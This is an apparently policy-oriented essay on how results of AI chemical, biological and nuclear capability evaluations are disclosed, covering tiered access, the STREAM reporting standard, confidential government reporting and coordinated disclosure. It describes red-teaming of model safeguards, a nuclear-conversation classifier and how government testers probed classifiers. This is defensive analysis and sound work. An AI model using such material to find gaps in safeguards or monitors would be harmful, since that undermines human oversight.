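The observatory would have a public website with high-level summaries and charts. RAND would reserve the more detailed dashboards and assessments for trusted governments, which would also get early warning of new high-risk capabilities. RAND also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter a tool's characteristics and release plans and get back an estimate of the risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND does not want anyone to treat the result as a safety certificate.

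The plan fits the argument for tiers well, since each group would get information it could act on, but it is weak in what it offers independent scientists. Zakaria lists researchers among those the observatory would support through briefings and the calculator, but the detailed assessments are for governments. Outside biologists are among the people most likely to notice that a tool has the wrong rating, and a briefing may not give them enough detail to spot the error.

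As of early October 2026, RAND still described the observatory as in development, and it does not appear to have launched. Until it does, governments have the 2025 ratings of 57 tools. Most of those tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them, so many of today's most advanced tools have probably appeared since.

RAND also published a risk-scoring tool in February 2026 that scores severity and actor skill separately, whereas the Global Risk Index combines its ratings into one colour. Separate scores suit readers with different worries. Suppose one biological tool could contribute to very severe harm but only in an expert's hands, while another could contribute to less severe harm in a beginner's. A combined score might rank them equal, even though an agency that watches hostile states would want to know about the first and a police force worried about lone amateurs about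 the second.

A separate skill score would also help an index-builder decide what belongs in each tier. The details most worth withholding, by Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, are those that would help people who could not have worked them out alone.

### What belongs in each tier

AI companies face a similar choice whenever they test a new model for dangerous biological abilities. In March 2025, their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which proposes dividing the contents of an evaluation into 18 items and assigning each to one of three tiers. Eight of the items can move to a different tier if the results are worrying or reassuring enough.

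| Tier | Who sees it | Items that normally stay | Items that can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, profile of the participants, methods and results of public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, ways of enhancing the model |
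| 3 | The developer and others responsible for containing the risk, including government agencies where appropriate | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a named model |

Under this scheme, a public report on a benchmark would give the model's accuracy, a general level of risk before and after safeguards, and one example question with any hazardous details removed. If people took part in the study, the report would describe their training in biology and their experience with the AI system, which readers need to interpret any uplift.

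A *threat model* is an account of who might cause harm and how. The forum would share full threat models only with trusted contacts, and would mostly withhold the ones for the gravest threats even from those contacts. The third tier includes findings such as a specific way to make a particular model give dangerous answers. The developer, and perhaps a national security agency, needs to hear about such a finding immediately.

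Evaluators may also share an item more widely, either once the developer has fixed the weakness or after a set time, for which the forum suggests 12 months as an example. The time limit works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, since a year should be enough to repair it. It works badly for an open-weight model, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded, and the weakness will be just as useful to an attacker after 12 months.

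The forum's advice on naming models is harder to apply. It says reports should normally name the models tested, but should avoid drawing attention to any that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. It also gives public availability as a reason to name a model, because outside security experts can then help to fix it. These recommendations conflict when a poorly safeguarded model is already publicly available. The forum advises against naming such a model if its weakness could significantly increase biological risk.

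Letting the results decide what is published creates a problem of its own, because readers can learn from the gaps. Suppose 10% of evaluations find something dangerous. Evaluators withhold the model's name in 90% of those cases and, for unrelated commercial reasons, in 5% of the harmless ones. If a reader can tell from the timing or the publisher which model a nameless report is about, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to

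$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%$$

The forum also reports a suggestion that would make this worse. Some experts want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since outsiders should be able to test such a claim and there is less to hide. That is sensible for each evaluation on its own, but if a company publishes forty pages about every harmless model and two paragraphs about a dangerous one, readers can infer the result from the length of the report.

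The best remedy is to decide on the public format before anyone sees the results, which follows Lewis and colleagues' advice to settle what to publish before doing the work. The UK AI Security Institute's trend lines satisfy this condition because they leave out every model's name, so readers can't infer anything from a missing name.

The forum's members and advisers disagreed about whether developers should publish how they had enhanced a model to get its best performance. Many experts wanted this published because a score means little without it, but others feared that malicious users would copy the methods. The forum put the details in the second tier and suggested that developers could tell the public how much effort they had spent or what general approach they had used. The UK institute did something like this when it reported how long its staff had spent improving one system's supporting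 software.

These are preliminary recommendations from an industry body, and a company's commercial interests can influence how it applies them. The same company often builds the model, evaluates it and decides, within any legal rules on redaction, whether the result is too hazardous to publish. Findings that would embarrass the company can end up in the third tier alongside those that would help an attacker, and the public can't tell which are which. The scheme is more credible when an outside body, such as a government institute, also sees the restricted material.

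### Checking who is asking

Somebody has to decide who may see a restricted tier, and biologists have some experience with this. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms before they can see the data.

Carter and Butchello (2026) extend the practice to AI in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Under *managed access*, only users who have passed some check can use a tool that could contribute to biological risk. The framework covers the tools rather than reports about them, but the hosts of a gated index would also have to decide who gets access.

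The checks depend on how risky the tool is and what kind of access the user gets. A user might download the whole model, including its code, training data and trained parameters, or only send it requests through an application programming interface (API) while it runs on the host's computers. API access is safer because the host keeps control of the tool and its safeguards, so Carter and Butchello relax the checks by one level for API users.

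| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

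Users would show that they are identifiable and legitimate by confirming an email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. Those who must also give a reason might have a video call or show official identification, and the host would look for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the host would check documents such as a grant award and might phone a colleague who knows about the work.

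An index could use this scheme almost unchanged. Anyone could see the trend, registered researchers could see results for each type of tool, and only people with a specific project, such as testing the Red tools, could see tool names. The difference between an API and a download also applies here. A host that emails the full ratings loses control of them, but a host that shows them on a dashboard can record what each reader views and block bulk copying.

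In one of Carter and Butchello's six case studies, the host shares even less. A US national laboratory has built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and considers it risky to release. When a federal agency wants to know about a scenario, the laboratory runs the model and explains the results in briefings, so the agency never handles the model itself. This arrangement has protected the model, but the computing required limits how many questions the laboratory can answer, and few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists cannot inspect.

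Scientists have also applied tiered access to the data behind a published paper. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and concluded that some of their data and software could be misused. Microsoft, which carried out the study, arranged tiered access to this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The paper is public, but researchers have to apply for the restricted material.

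Carter and Butchello also interviewed an unnamed small international organisation with similar material to protect. It was considering several tiers of access, based on whether it had verified an applicant's identity and connection to the life sciences, and whether the applicant gave a reasonable explanation for wanting the material. Users would sign an agreement whose terms depended on their tier. The organisation expected each application to take staff time, and thought it might also need to pay lawyers.

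Arrangements like these answer the common complaint that restricting data forces a journal's readers to take the findings on trust. Other specialists can still check the work, and companies that screen DNA orders can use it to improve their defences. There is less evidence on whether the checks on who gets access keep out dangerous people. The framework rests on interviews, a workshop and comparisons with existing practice. Most of the checks establish that someone belongs to the scientific community, so they would stop a stranger using a false name more easily than a working scientist with bad intentions.

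Support for restricting access is growing. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covers an August RAND report that sets out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. One is to protect biological tools and datasets, including some that are contributing to medical advances.

### Arbitrary gatekeepers and excluded researchers

Critics of tiered disclosure object that it lets a few people decide who learns what, and that they may do so arbitrarily. Carter and Butchello's interviews give the critics some support. In many of the case studies, the organisations had decided ad hoc, with limited guidance, that their material was risky. The framework doesn't remove discretion either, and its authors accept that decisions about applicants will ultimately depend on the good-faith judgement of whoever makes them.

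Hosts can at least publish their rules for granting access. A list of what applicants must show isn't hazardous, even when the restricted material is. Carter and Butchello want the criteria to be transparent, defensible and applied consistently. Giving reasons for refusals and letting someone else review them would also help. Attackers could read the criteria and prepare for them, so access to the most sensitive tier should depend on checks that are hard to fake, such as a conversation with a colleague who knows the project.

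Critics also fear that scientists in poorer countries will be shut out, and that problem is harder to solve. Checking for an institutional email address and a publication record favours established universities. Staff at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South, may have every right to the material but fewer ways to prove it. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this concern. They wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated check, to assess applications. The framework therefore lets applicants who lack the usual credentials offer a reasonable explanation. Another participant thought that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users.

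Excluding countries from the detailed results would be unfair and would also create a security problem. The tools in the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries, so the people able to fix or restrain a dangerous tool are spread just as widely. RAND has promised detailed dashboards to trusted governments, but its description of the observatory does not define "trusted". If only a few allies qualify, the authorities in the country where a Red tool was built might know less about it than officials on another continent.

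Scientists also need to trust whoever runs the platform. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected international scientists to find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One thought scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. An international host might reassure some of them, but it would still need money for computing, software and staff. Small academic groups with high staff turnover would struggle to keep up even the simpler checks. Carter and Butchello therefore ask funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

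A good platform can give more people access to a biological tool than publishing its code would, even if it checks who they are. A scientist without the computers to run a free tool or the expertise to install it gains little from downloading it, but can use it if a host runs it and provides a simple interface. Openness advocates sometimes assume that any gate reduces access, and this is a good reply for tools. It works less well for an index, where the restricted material is a list that anyone could read.

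Giving more people access to an index makes it fairer but less secure. Admitting another 950 researchers to a tier of 50 would make it much fairer, but in the earlier example it would raise the chance of a leak from 5% to 63%. A host could answer questions instead of sharing the list, but if it told any registered user the colour of any tool, 1,131 questions would recover every rating. It would have to limit the number of questions or tell developers only about their own tools. Under the second option, a small laboratory in a poor country would learn that its tool was Red as soon as a famous university would learn the same about its own, and neither would see the other names on the list.

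## The case for publishing enough for outsiders to check

Tiered disclosure gives most readers only a summary, so they have to trust the people who saw the rest. Supporters of fuller publication accept that test questions and answer keys should stay private. But they think companies and index-builders also withhold a lot of harmless information that outsiders need to understand what a score means.

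A score depends on the test as well as on the system. Guessing gets about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, but close to zero on questions that require written answers. The same system may also do much better with a search engine or several attempts.

Missing details can hide mistakes about the pace of progress. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. A reader would have concluded that progress on this skill had stopped. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio later recommended a version in which the model must find every right answer, on which o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) could point this out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* because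 OpenAI had at least stated which version it used.

Companies that test their own models also have an interest in the result. A company could test its model with refusals switched on and present the low score as a sign of low ability. Vague standards make this easier. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A company can call almost any result reassuring if outsiders don't know how hard the test was or what score the company would have found worrying.

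### The STREAM standard

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials and agreed on lists of what every trial report must contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar list for AI. It sets out what companies should report about benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities in their *model reports*, the documents they publish about a new model and its safety tests. The team included people from SecureBio, which writes such tests, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies.

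STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the company should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | The ability tested and the kind of attacker it might help; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; one example question and answer |
| Test and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote and checked the answer key, who or what graded the answers |
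| Model set-up | 3 | Version tested, safeguards in place, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model's results | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Which experts took the test, their scores, and the time and tools they had; or why there were none and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely near-term progress, time spent considering the results, disagreements |

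The kind of attacker matters because a test of how much a model helps beginners may show little about how much it helps professionals. The term "beginner" also needs defining. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that existing studies define non-experts so differently that their results are hard to compare.

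McCaslin and colleagues want companies to say in advance how they will interpret a score. A "rule-out" threshold is a score low enough to show that the model lacks a worrying ability, and a "rule-in" threshold is a score high enough to show that the model has the ability. Many tests can support only one of these conclusions. If a model fails an easy test, it is probably weak, but passing the same test proves little.

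The safeguards in place during a test also affect the score. Refusals usually lower it, but in two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. Readers therefore need to know which version was tested. An outside evaluator can tell them without revealing any questions. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) stated that OpenAI's biology filters were off and that the model was a candidate for launch.

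Poor reporting can also exaggerate danger. If the human experts had too little time or no reason to try hard, their scores will be low and the model will look more capable than it is, so STREAM covers the experts' working conditions as well as their scores. On tests where models surpassed the experts long ago, a company may explain why it did not compare the model with humans and offer a different comparison. But if it compares a new model only with earlier ones, each model can look like a small step while the overall level of capability becomes dangerous.

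A reviewer gives a report 1 point for each criterion it fully meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet. For example, a company gets half a point for publishing a score's margin of error and the other half for also stating how many times it ran the test. Reviewers grade each test separately, but they can apply the criteria on interpretation once to the whole report. They count only information in the report itself, not information published elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every applicable criterion.

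A company can leave out sensitive details without losing points, as long as it says that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body about them. It can also black out the hazardous parts of an example question.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a high grade is not evidence that a model is safe. A company could score full marks by describing a useless test in perfect detail, although readers could then see that it was useless.

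### What companies leave out

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues published a study comparing three model reports against STREAM. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. For Gemini, only one analyst did the initial grading. The team sent its judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

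OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies often left out different information. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each at least partly met by at least one company, so every company could improve a good deal by copying the others. Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern in safety policies, where the median score was 18% and a company that adopted every competitor's best practice would have scored 54%.

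No company met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were example questions, a full account of how the testers set up the model, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no example, so readers couldn't tell whether they required simple facts or difficult reasoning.

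Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the company's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three. The expert scores considerably change the impression the chart gives, though one comparison is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

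The study covers only three reports from a few months, which can't represent a whole industry, and all three authors helped write the standard they applied. They accept that reasonable people might grade some items differently. They also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

The sample also leaves out the least open companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, tabulated what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for its Llama 4 model but gave no details of the method, and the institute found no description of chemical or biological tests by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The institute also lists human comparisons in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which Reed and colleagues say were missing. The two groups may have read different versions of the report or counted different things as a comparison. A standard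 with written definitions would help settle such disagreements.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the STREAM comparison on reports from 2026. The nearest substitute, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers safety reporting in general. It compares Anthropic's report on those 2026 models with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best results because these depended on private test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed some worse safety results, but under a reassuring headline. Simula saw similar problems at the other companies, so the weaknesses Reed and colleagues found have probably not disappeared.

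The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a Meta model, is a better example. It divides its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of high-risk skills. It also links them to the two outcomes Meta wants to prevent, one involving less skilled attackers and the other highly skilled ones. This tells readers what the tests are for without revealing the private questions.

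### Two reports of the same score

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 60% on a private biology test of 400 questions. To most people, 60% sounds like a mediocre exam result, and the company adds that it considers the risk acceptable. Here are two fuller reports that would both be consistent with the announcement:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 60% | 60% |
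| Experts' average score | 85% | 40% |
| Attempts at each question | Ten, with a mark if any is right | One |
| Tools allowed | Web search and scientific software | None |
| Threshold set before the test | Below 70% rules out expert-level ability | 40% or more triggers stronger protection |

In Report A, the model had every advantage and still finished well below the experts and below the rule-out threshold. Its single answers are also much worse than 60% suggests. If all the questions are equally hard and each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of being right, then

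$$1 - (1 - p)^{10} = 0.60$$

which gives $p \approx 0.09$. A user who asked once would get the right answer about 9% of the time.

In Report B, the model beat the experts by 20 points with one attempt and no tools, and it passed the threshold for stronger protection. Its score would probably rise with tools or more attempts. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right would be $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%. That is an upper limit, because some questions are harder than others and a user would still have to recognise the right answer. The company's claim that the risk is acceptable is hard to believe unless it has added the stronger protection.

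The number of questions matters too. If the questions are a fair sample of the skill, the standard error of a 60% score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the conclusion in each report holds. With 33 questions, as in Anthropic's private set, the margin would be about 17 points. The true figure in Report A could then be above 70%, and the company could no longer rule out the ability.

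The threshold is useful only because the company set it before the test. A company that saw the result in Report B first could have announced that only scores above 70% were worrying.

Neither report reveals a question, an answer or even the branch of biology. An attacker could learn from Report B that the model outperforms experts, which the original announcement had concealed. That is a real risk, but it comes from publishing the finding. The same method details in Report A would give an attacker almost nothing.

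### Are the missing details hazardous?

Companies can object that a test's method is sometimes as hazardous as its questions. Attackers could copy the techniques testers used to get the best performance from a model. A detailed threat description could give them ideas, and an example question shows what specialists think is worth asking.

This objection applies only to the STREAM criteria that could call for hazardous material. By a cautious count, these are seven of the 28: the description of the threat, the example question, the instructions for an automatic grader, the safeguards and attempts to bypass them, the model's set-up, the results under different set-ups, and disagreements among staff. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the other 21, which cover matters such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and how long the safety team had to consider the results.

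Even for its best-reported test, Google DeepMind did not meet 14 of the 19 reporting criteria that applied. Publishing the missing information could have been hazardous for at most seven of those 14, so at least half of them could have been met safely.

The objection is stronger for the seven gaps that all three companies shared, which include two of the most notable, example questions and full details of the set-up. But a month before the first of these reports, the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had recommended publishing a redacted example, and OpenAI had published some in 2024. Companies may also worry that a published question will end up in the training data of later models, but they can publish one question and stop counting it in the score.

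The set-up is more difficult, and the forum's experts disagreed about it. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company publish as much as it safely can and show the rest to an independent body, which could check whether the testers had tried hard enough. This would also help separate safety from commercial secrecy, since a good way of getting more from a model is valuable to competitors as well as attackers. Readers would still have to trust the independent body, though some technical methods could reduce how much trust they need.

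Time is another constraint, because safety teams often work to tight release dates. But McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria can be met in a few sentences, and a company that has run a proper test should already have the information.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

How much a company should publish may also depend on what it is claiming. The Frontier Model Forum calls a claim that a model can't do something dangerous an "inability safety claim", and reports that some experts want more openness about every part of an evaluation that supports one. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, a company might instead publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the potentially harmful information private.

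There is a good logical reason for this asymmetry. One convincing demonstration can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability with probability $d$ if the model has it and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

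$$\frac{0.5(1 - d)}{0.5(1 - d) + 0.5} = \frac{1 - d}{2 - d}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a test for it never gives false alarms. If a weak test that detects the ability 40% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 37.5%. It falls to about 5% if the test is strong enough to detect the ability 95% of the time. A company could describe both results in the same words, so a reader would need to know about the attempts, tools and safeguards to tell them apart. The reader has less need to know how good the test was if it finds the ability, because without false alarms either test would find it only in a model that has it. Real tests do give false alarms, for example when a model has seen the answers in training, so a positive finding needs some supporting detail too.

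Claims of inability deserve this extra scrutiny because developers rely on them heavily. Stelling and colleagues list them among the main arguments developers can use to show that a powerful model is acceptably safe. Yet according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a harmful ability. When a company says its model lacks one, a bare score doesn't let readers judge how well the evidence supports that claim.

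These claims also go out of date. Users often find ways to get more from a model after its release, particularly if they can download and modify it. STREAM therefore requires a forecast of how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and also over the next one to two years if the model is open-weight. A company should also be careful about publishing specialised techniques, even ones that failed to draw out a dangerous ability, because they might work on its next model.

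If every report included the same minimum information, readers would find it harder to guess a result from the amount of detail. The minimum could cover the number of questions, the comparison with experts, the margin of error, the number of attempts, the general types of tools and the threshold. Companies claiming that a model lacks an ability would add more about how hard they had tried to find it, either in public or through a statement from an independent body.

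## The case for confidential reporting to governments

A company can redact part of an example question, but some findings are hazardous as a whole. If testers published the name of a new model and the kind of weapon it reliably helps with, attackers would learn which model to use and what to use it for. Supporters of confidential reporting would send such findings to a government body that can act on them and give the public only a broad level of danger or a short summary.

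The argument for tiers is that details should go to readers who can act on them, and it is even stronger for findings like this. Security officials may know from intelligence whether anyone is trying to build that kind of weapon. They can quietly warn laboratories and suppliers, pay for countermeasures, or ask the company to delay a release.

Confidential reporting can also let governments learn about a dangerous capability sooner. Before a company publishes a report on one, its lawyers and press officers will want to read it, and the report usually comes out with the product. A private briefing can happen while the testers are still unsure what they have found. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) mentions briefings on new capabilities, emerging threats, and preliminary findings from a company's own red-teaming. Companies have little reason to publish preliminary findings, but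 these are probably what an agency would most like to hear.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because governments already keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. A private company can't write a good test of that knowledge. Its staff don't know the right answers, and officials can't lawfully tell them unless they have security clearances. If a model said something accurate about weapon design, probably nobody at the company could confirm it.

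Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

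Testing the classifier was difficult because neither side could show the other its data. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations instead. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated test cases from them (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

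The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. Every error was a missed concerning conversation, so if $h$ is the share of test conversations that were concerning,

$$0.052\,h = 0.038, \qquad h \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were concerning, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. If the test included 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even at a rate of 1%, if one real conversation in 10,000 is concerning, the classifier would raise about 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones in a million conversations.

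Anthropic found some false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about the news. Anthropic cleared them with a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together. It also reported that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from its own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running. But it gave no error rates for real use.

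The larger gap in the published account concerns the year of red-teaming. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA concluded, whether newer models gave more help with a nuclear weapon than older ones, or how much help any of them could give, even as a broad level. Without this information, the public can't judge how much the safeguard was needed, though it can judge how well the safeguard did on a test.

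The NNSA's work is good evidence for reporting to governments. The agency's classified knowledge led to a safeguard that Anthropic could not have built alone, and no public report would have had that result. The work is weaker evidence for telling the public so little, because a published sentence on whether the problem was getting worse would have given almost no help to anyone trying to build a bomb.

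The arrangement also suits nuclear weapons unusually well because, in the United States, a single agency holds most of the expertise and few people outside government have a legitimate need for the secret parts. Biologists, by contrast, publish most of what they know. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, though their arrangements for cyberattacks are better developed.

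### What a level reveals

If only officials see the full results, the public can still track AI capabilities through capability thresholds, as long as companies announce which thresholds each new model has reached.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and in September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. Readers could learn from these announcements that OpenAI thought a serious line had been reached, about seven months after its first "High" launch. OpenAI also said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Readers cannot learn from the label how far past the line Astra is, or how much a particular attacker would gain from it.

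A published level can hide large changes in ability. Suppose a company scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, sets thresholds at 40 and 70, and publishes only the level. Four successive models score 41, 55, 69 and 71. Nearly all the progress came before the fourth model, whose 2-point gain may be within the margin of error. But the public sees the same level for the first three models and a higher one for the fourth, so it would think that nothing had changed for two releases and that the fourth model was a breakthrough.

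Readers who see only a reassuring level can also miss a worrying finding. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. But it also wrote that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

Levels from different companies are hard to compare. "Critical" and "CB-2" describe different harms. Each company wrote its own definition and decides whether a model meets it. A company can also change its threshold. A public level is therefore useful only if its definition and every change to that definition are also public.

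Some of the lost detail could still go to officials. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposes dividing the range below a serious threshold into zones. Developers would report early signs of a dangerous ability as soon as they found them, before release. In the example above, with zones ten points wide, an official would have seen the climb from 41 to 69 while the public level stayed the same.

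Publishing a named capability level can also cause harm. Attackers can learn from a "Critical" rating which model to seek out, so the rating creates an attention hazard unless the developer controls access to the model. OpenAI could restrict Astra because it runs on computers that OpenAI or its partners control. A developer that announced a similar level for an open-weight model it had already released would draw attackers to a model it could not withdraw. For open-weight models, the confidential report would therefore have to come before release, while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

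### From discovery to response

A confidential report is useful only if it reaches an official who can respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a process for ensuring this in the United States. The process draws on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells its maker privately, often through a coordinating body, so that the maker can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it.

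The process starts when someone, such as the developer or an outside tester, finds evidence that a model has a capability that could threaten public safety or help defend against such a threat. They send the evidence to a clearinghouse, which O'Brien and colleagues call the coordinator.

The coordinator then sorts the reports. Many will describe abilities that are already known, or that look alarming only because a test was badly designed. The coordinator passes the important ones to people who can respond, whether in a government agency or a private company, and they investigate further and prepare a defence.

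In a shorter article, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed who should do these jobs. They wanted Congress to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, as the clearinghouse. Congress would also require developers of advanced models to send the Bureau the results of their dual-use evaluations. For each kind of threat, a named agency would lead a working group of officials, companies and civil society.

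In a hypothetical case, a developer's test before release shows that a model is much better than its predecessor at attacking a type of equipment used in power stations. The developer reports this to the bureau, whose staff see from earlier reports that two other companies have found something similar. They alert the agency responsible for the energy sector. Its working group tells the equipment's makers what to strengthen, and the developers delay wider access until the work is done. The public might hear only that AI systems' cyber abilities had reached a higher level.

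In this case, each company knew only its own result, so none could have seen the pattern. Detecting such patterns is the main advantage of a clearinghouse over separate briefings. Kraprayoon and colleagues also worried that no agency was clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats, so a warning could reach the government and still leave defenders too little time to act.

The comparison with software flaws is imperfect. The maker of a faulty program can usually repair it, after which the finder can publish the details with little risk. A dangerous capability is often part of what makes a model useful, and the developer may not be able to remove it. Repairs then have to be made elsewhere, for instance in power stations, and the report stays hazardous until they are finished, which may take years. The clearinghouse would accumulate reports of unsolved dangers, making it an attractive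 target for foreign spies.

A related proposal deals with problems that a company can repair. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends standard reports of flaws in AI systems, legal protection and rewards for researchers who find them, and a coordination centre to send each report to the organisations affected. The centre would handle harms such as bad mental health advice as well as security threats. The legal protection may be the most relevant part here, because an outside tester who fears a lawsuit might not report a dangerous capability.

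### What exists now

Existing arrangements are looser than a clearinghouse, and companies mostly take part by choice. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and publishes trend lines. Both receive access to models that the public doesn't have.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes that access. Anthropic told the government testers how its safeguards worked so that they could focus on the most likely weak points. The testers could also see how its classifiers scored their attempts, so they could tell whether a new attack was getting closer to success. At critical times the two sides talked every day. A public report would have been a poor substitute, because the testers needed to try something, see the result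 and try again.

The Frontier Model Forum runs a separate channel between companies, under an agreement that its *FMF Information Sharing* dates to March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the forum's director, Meserole (2026), named its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

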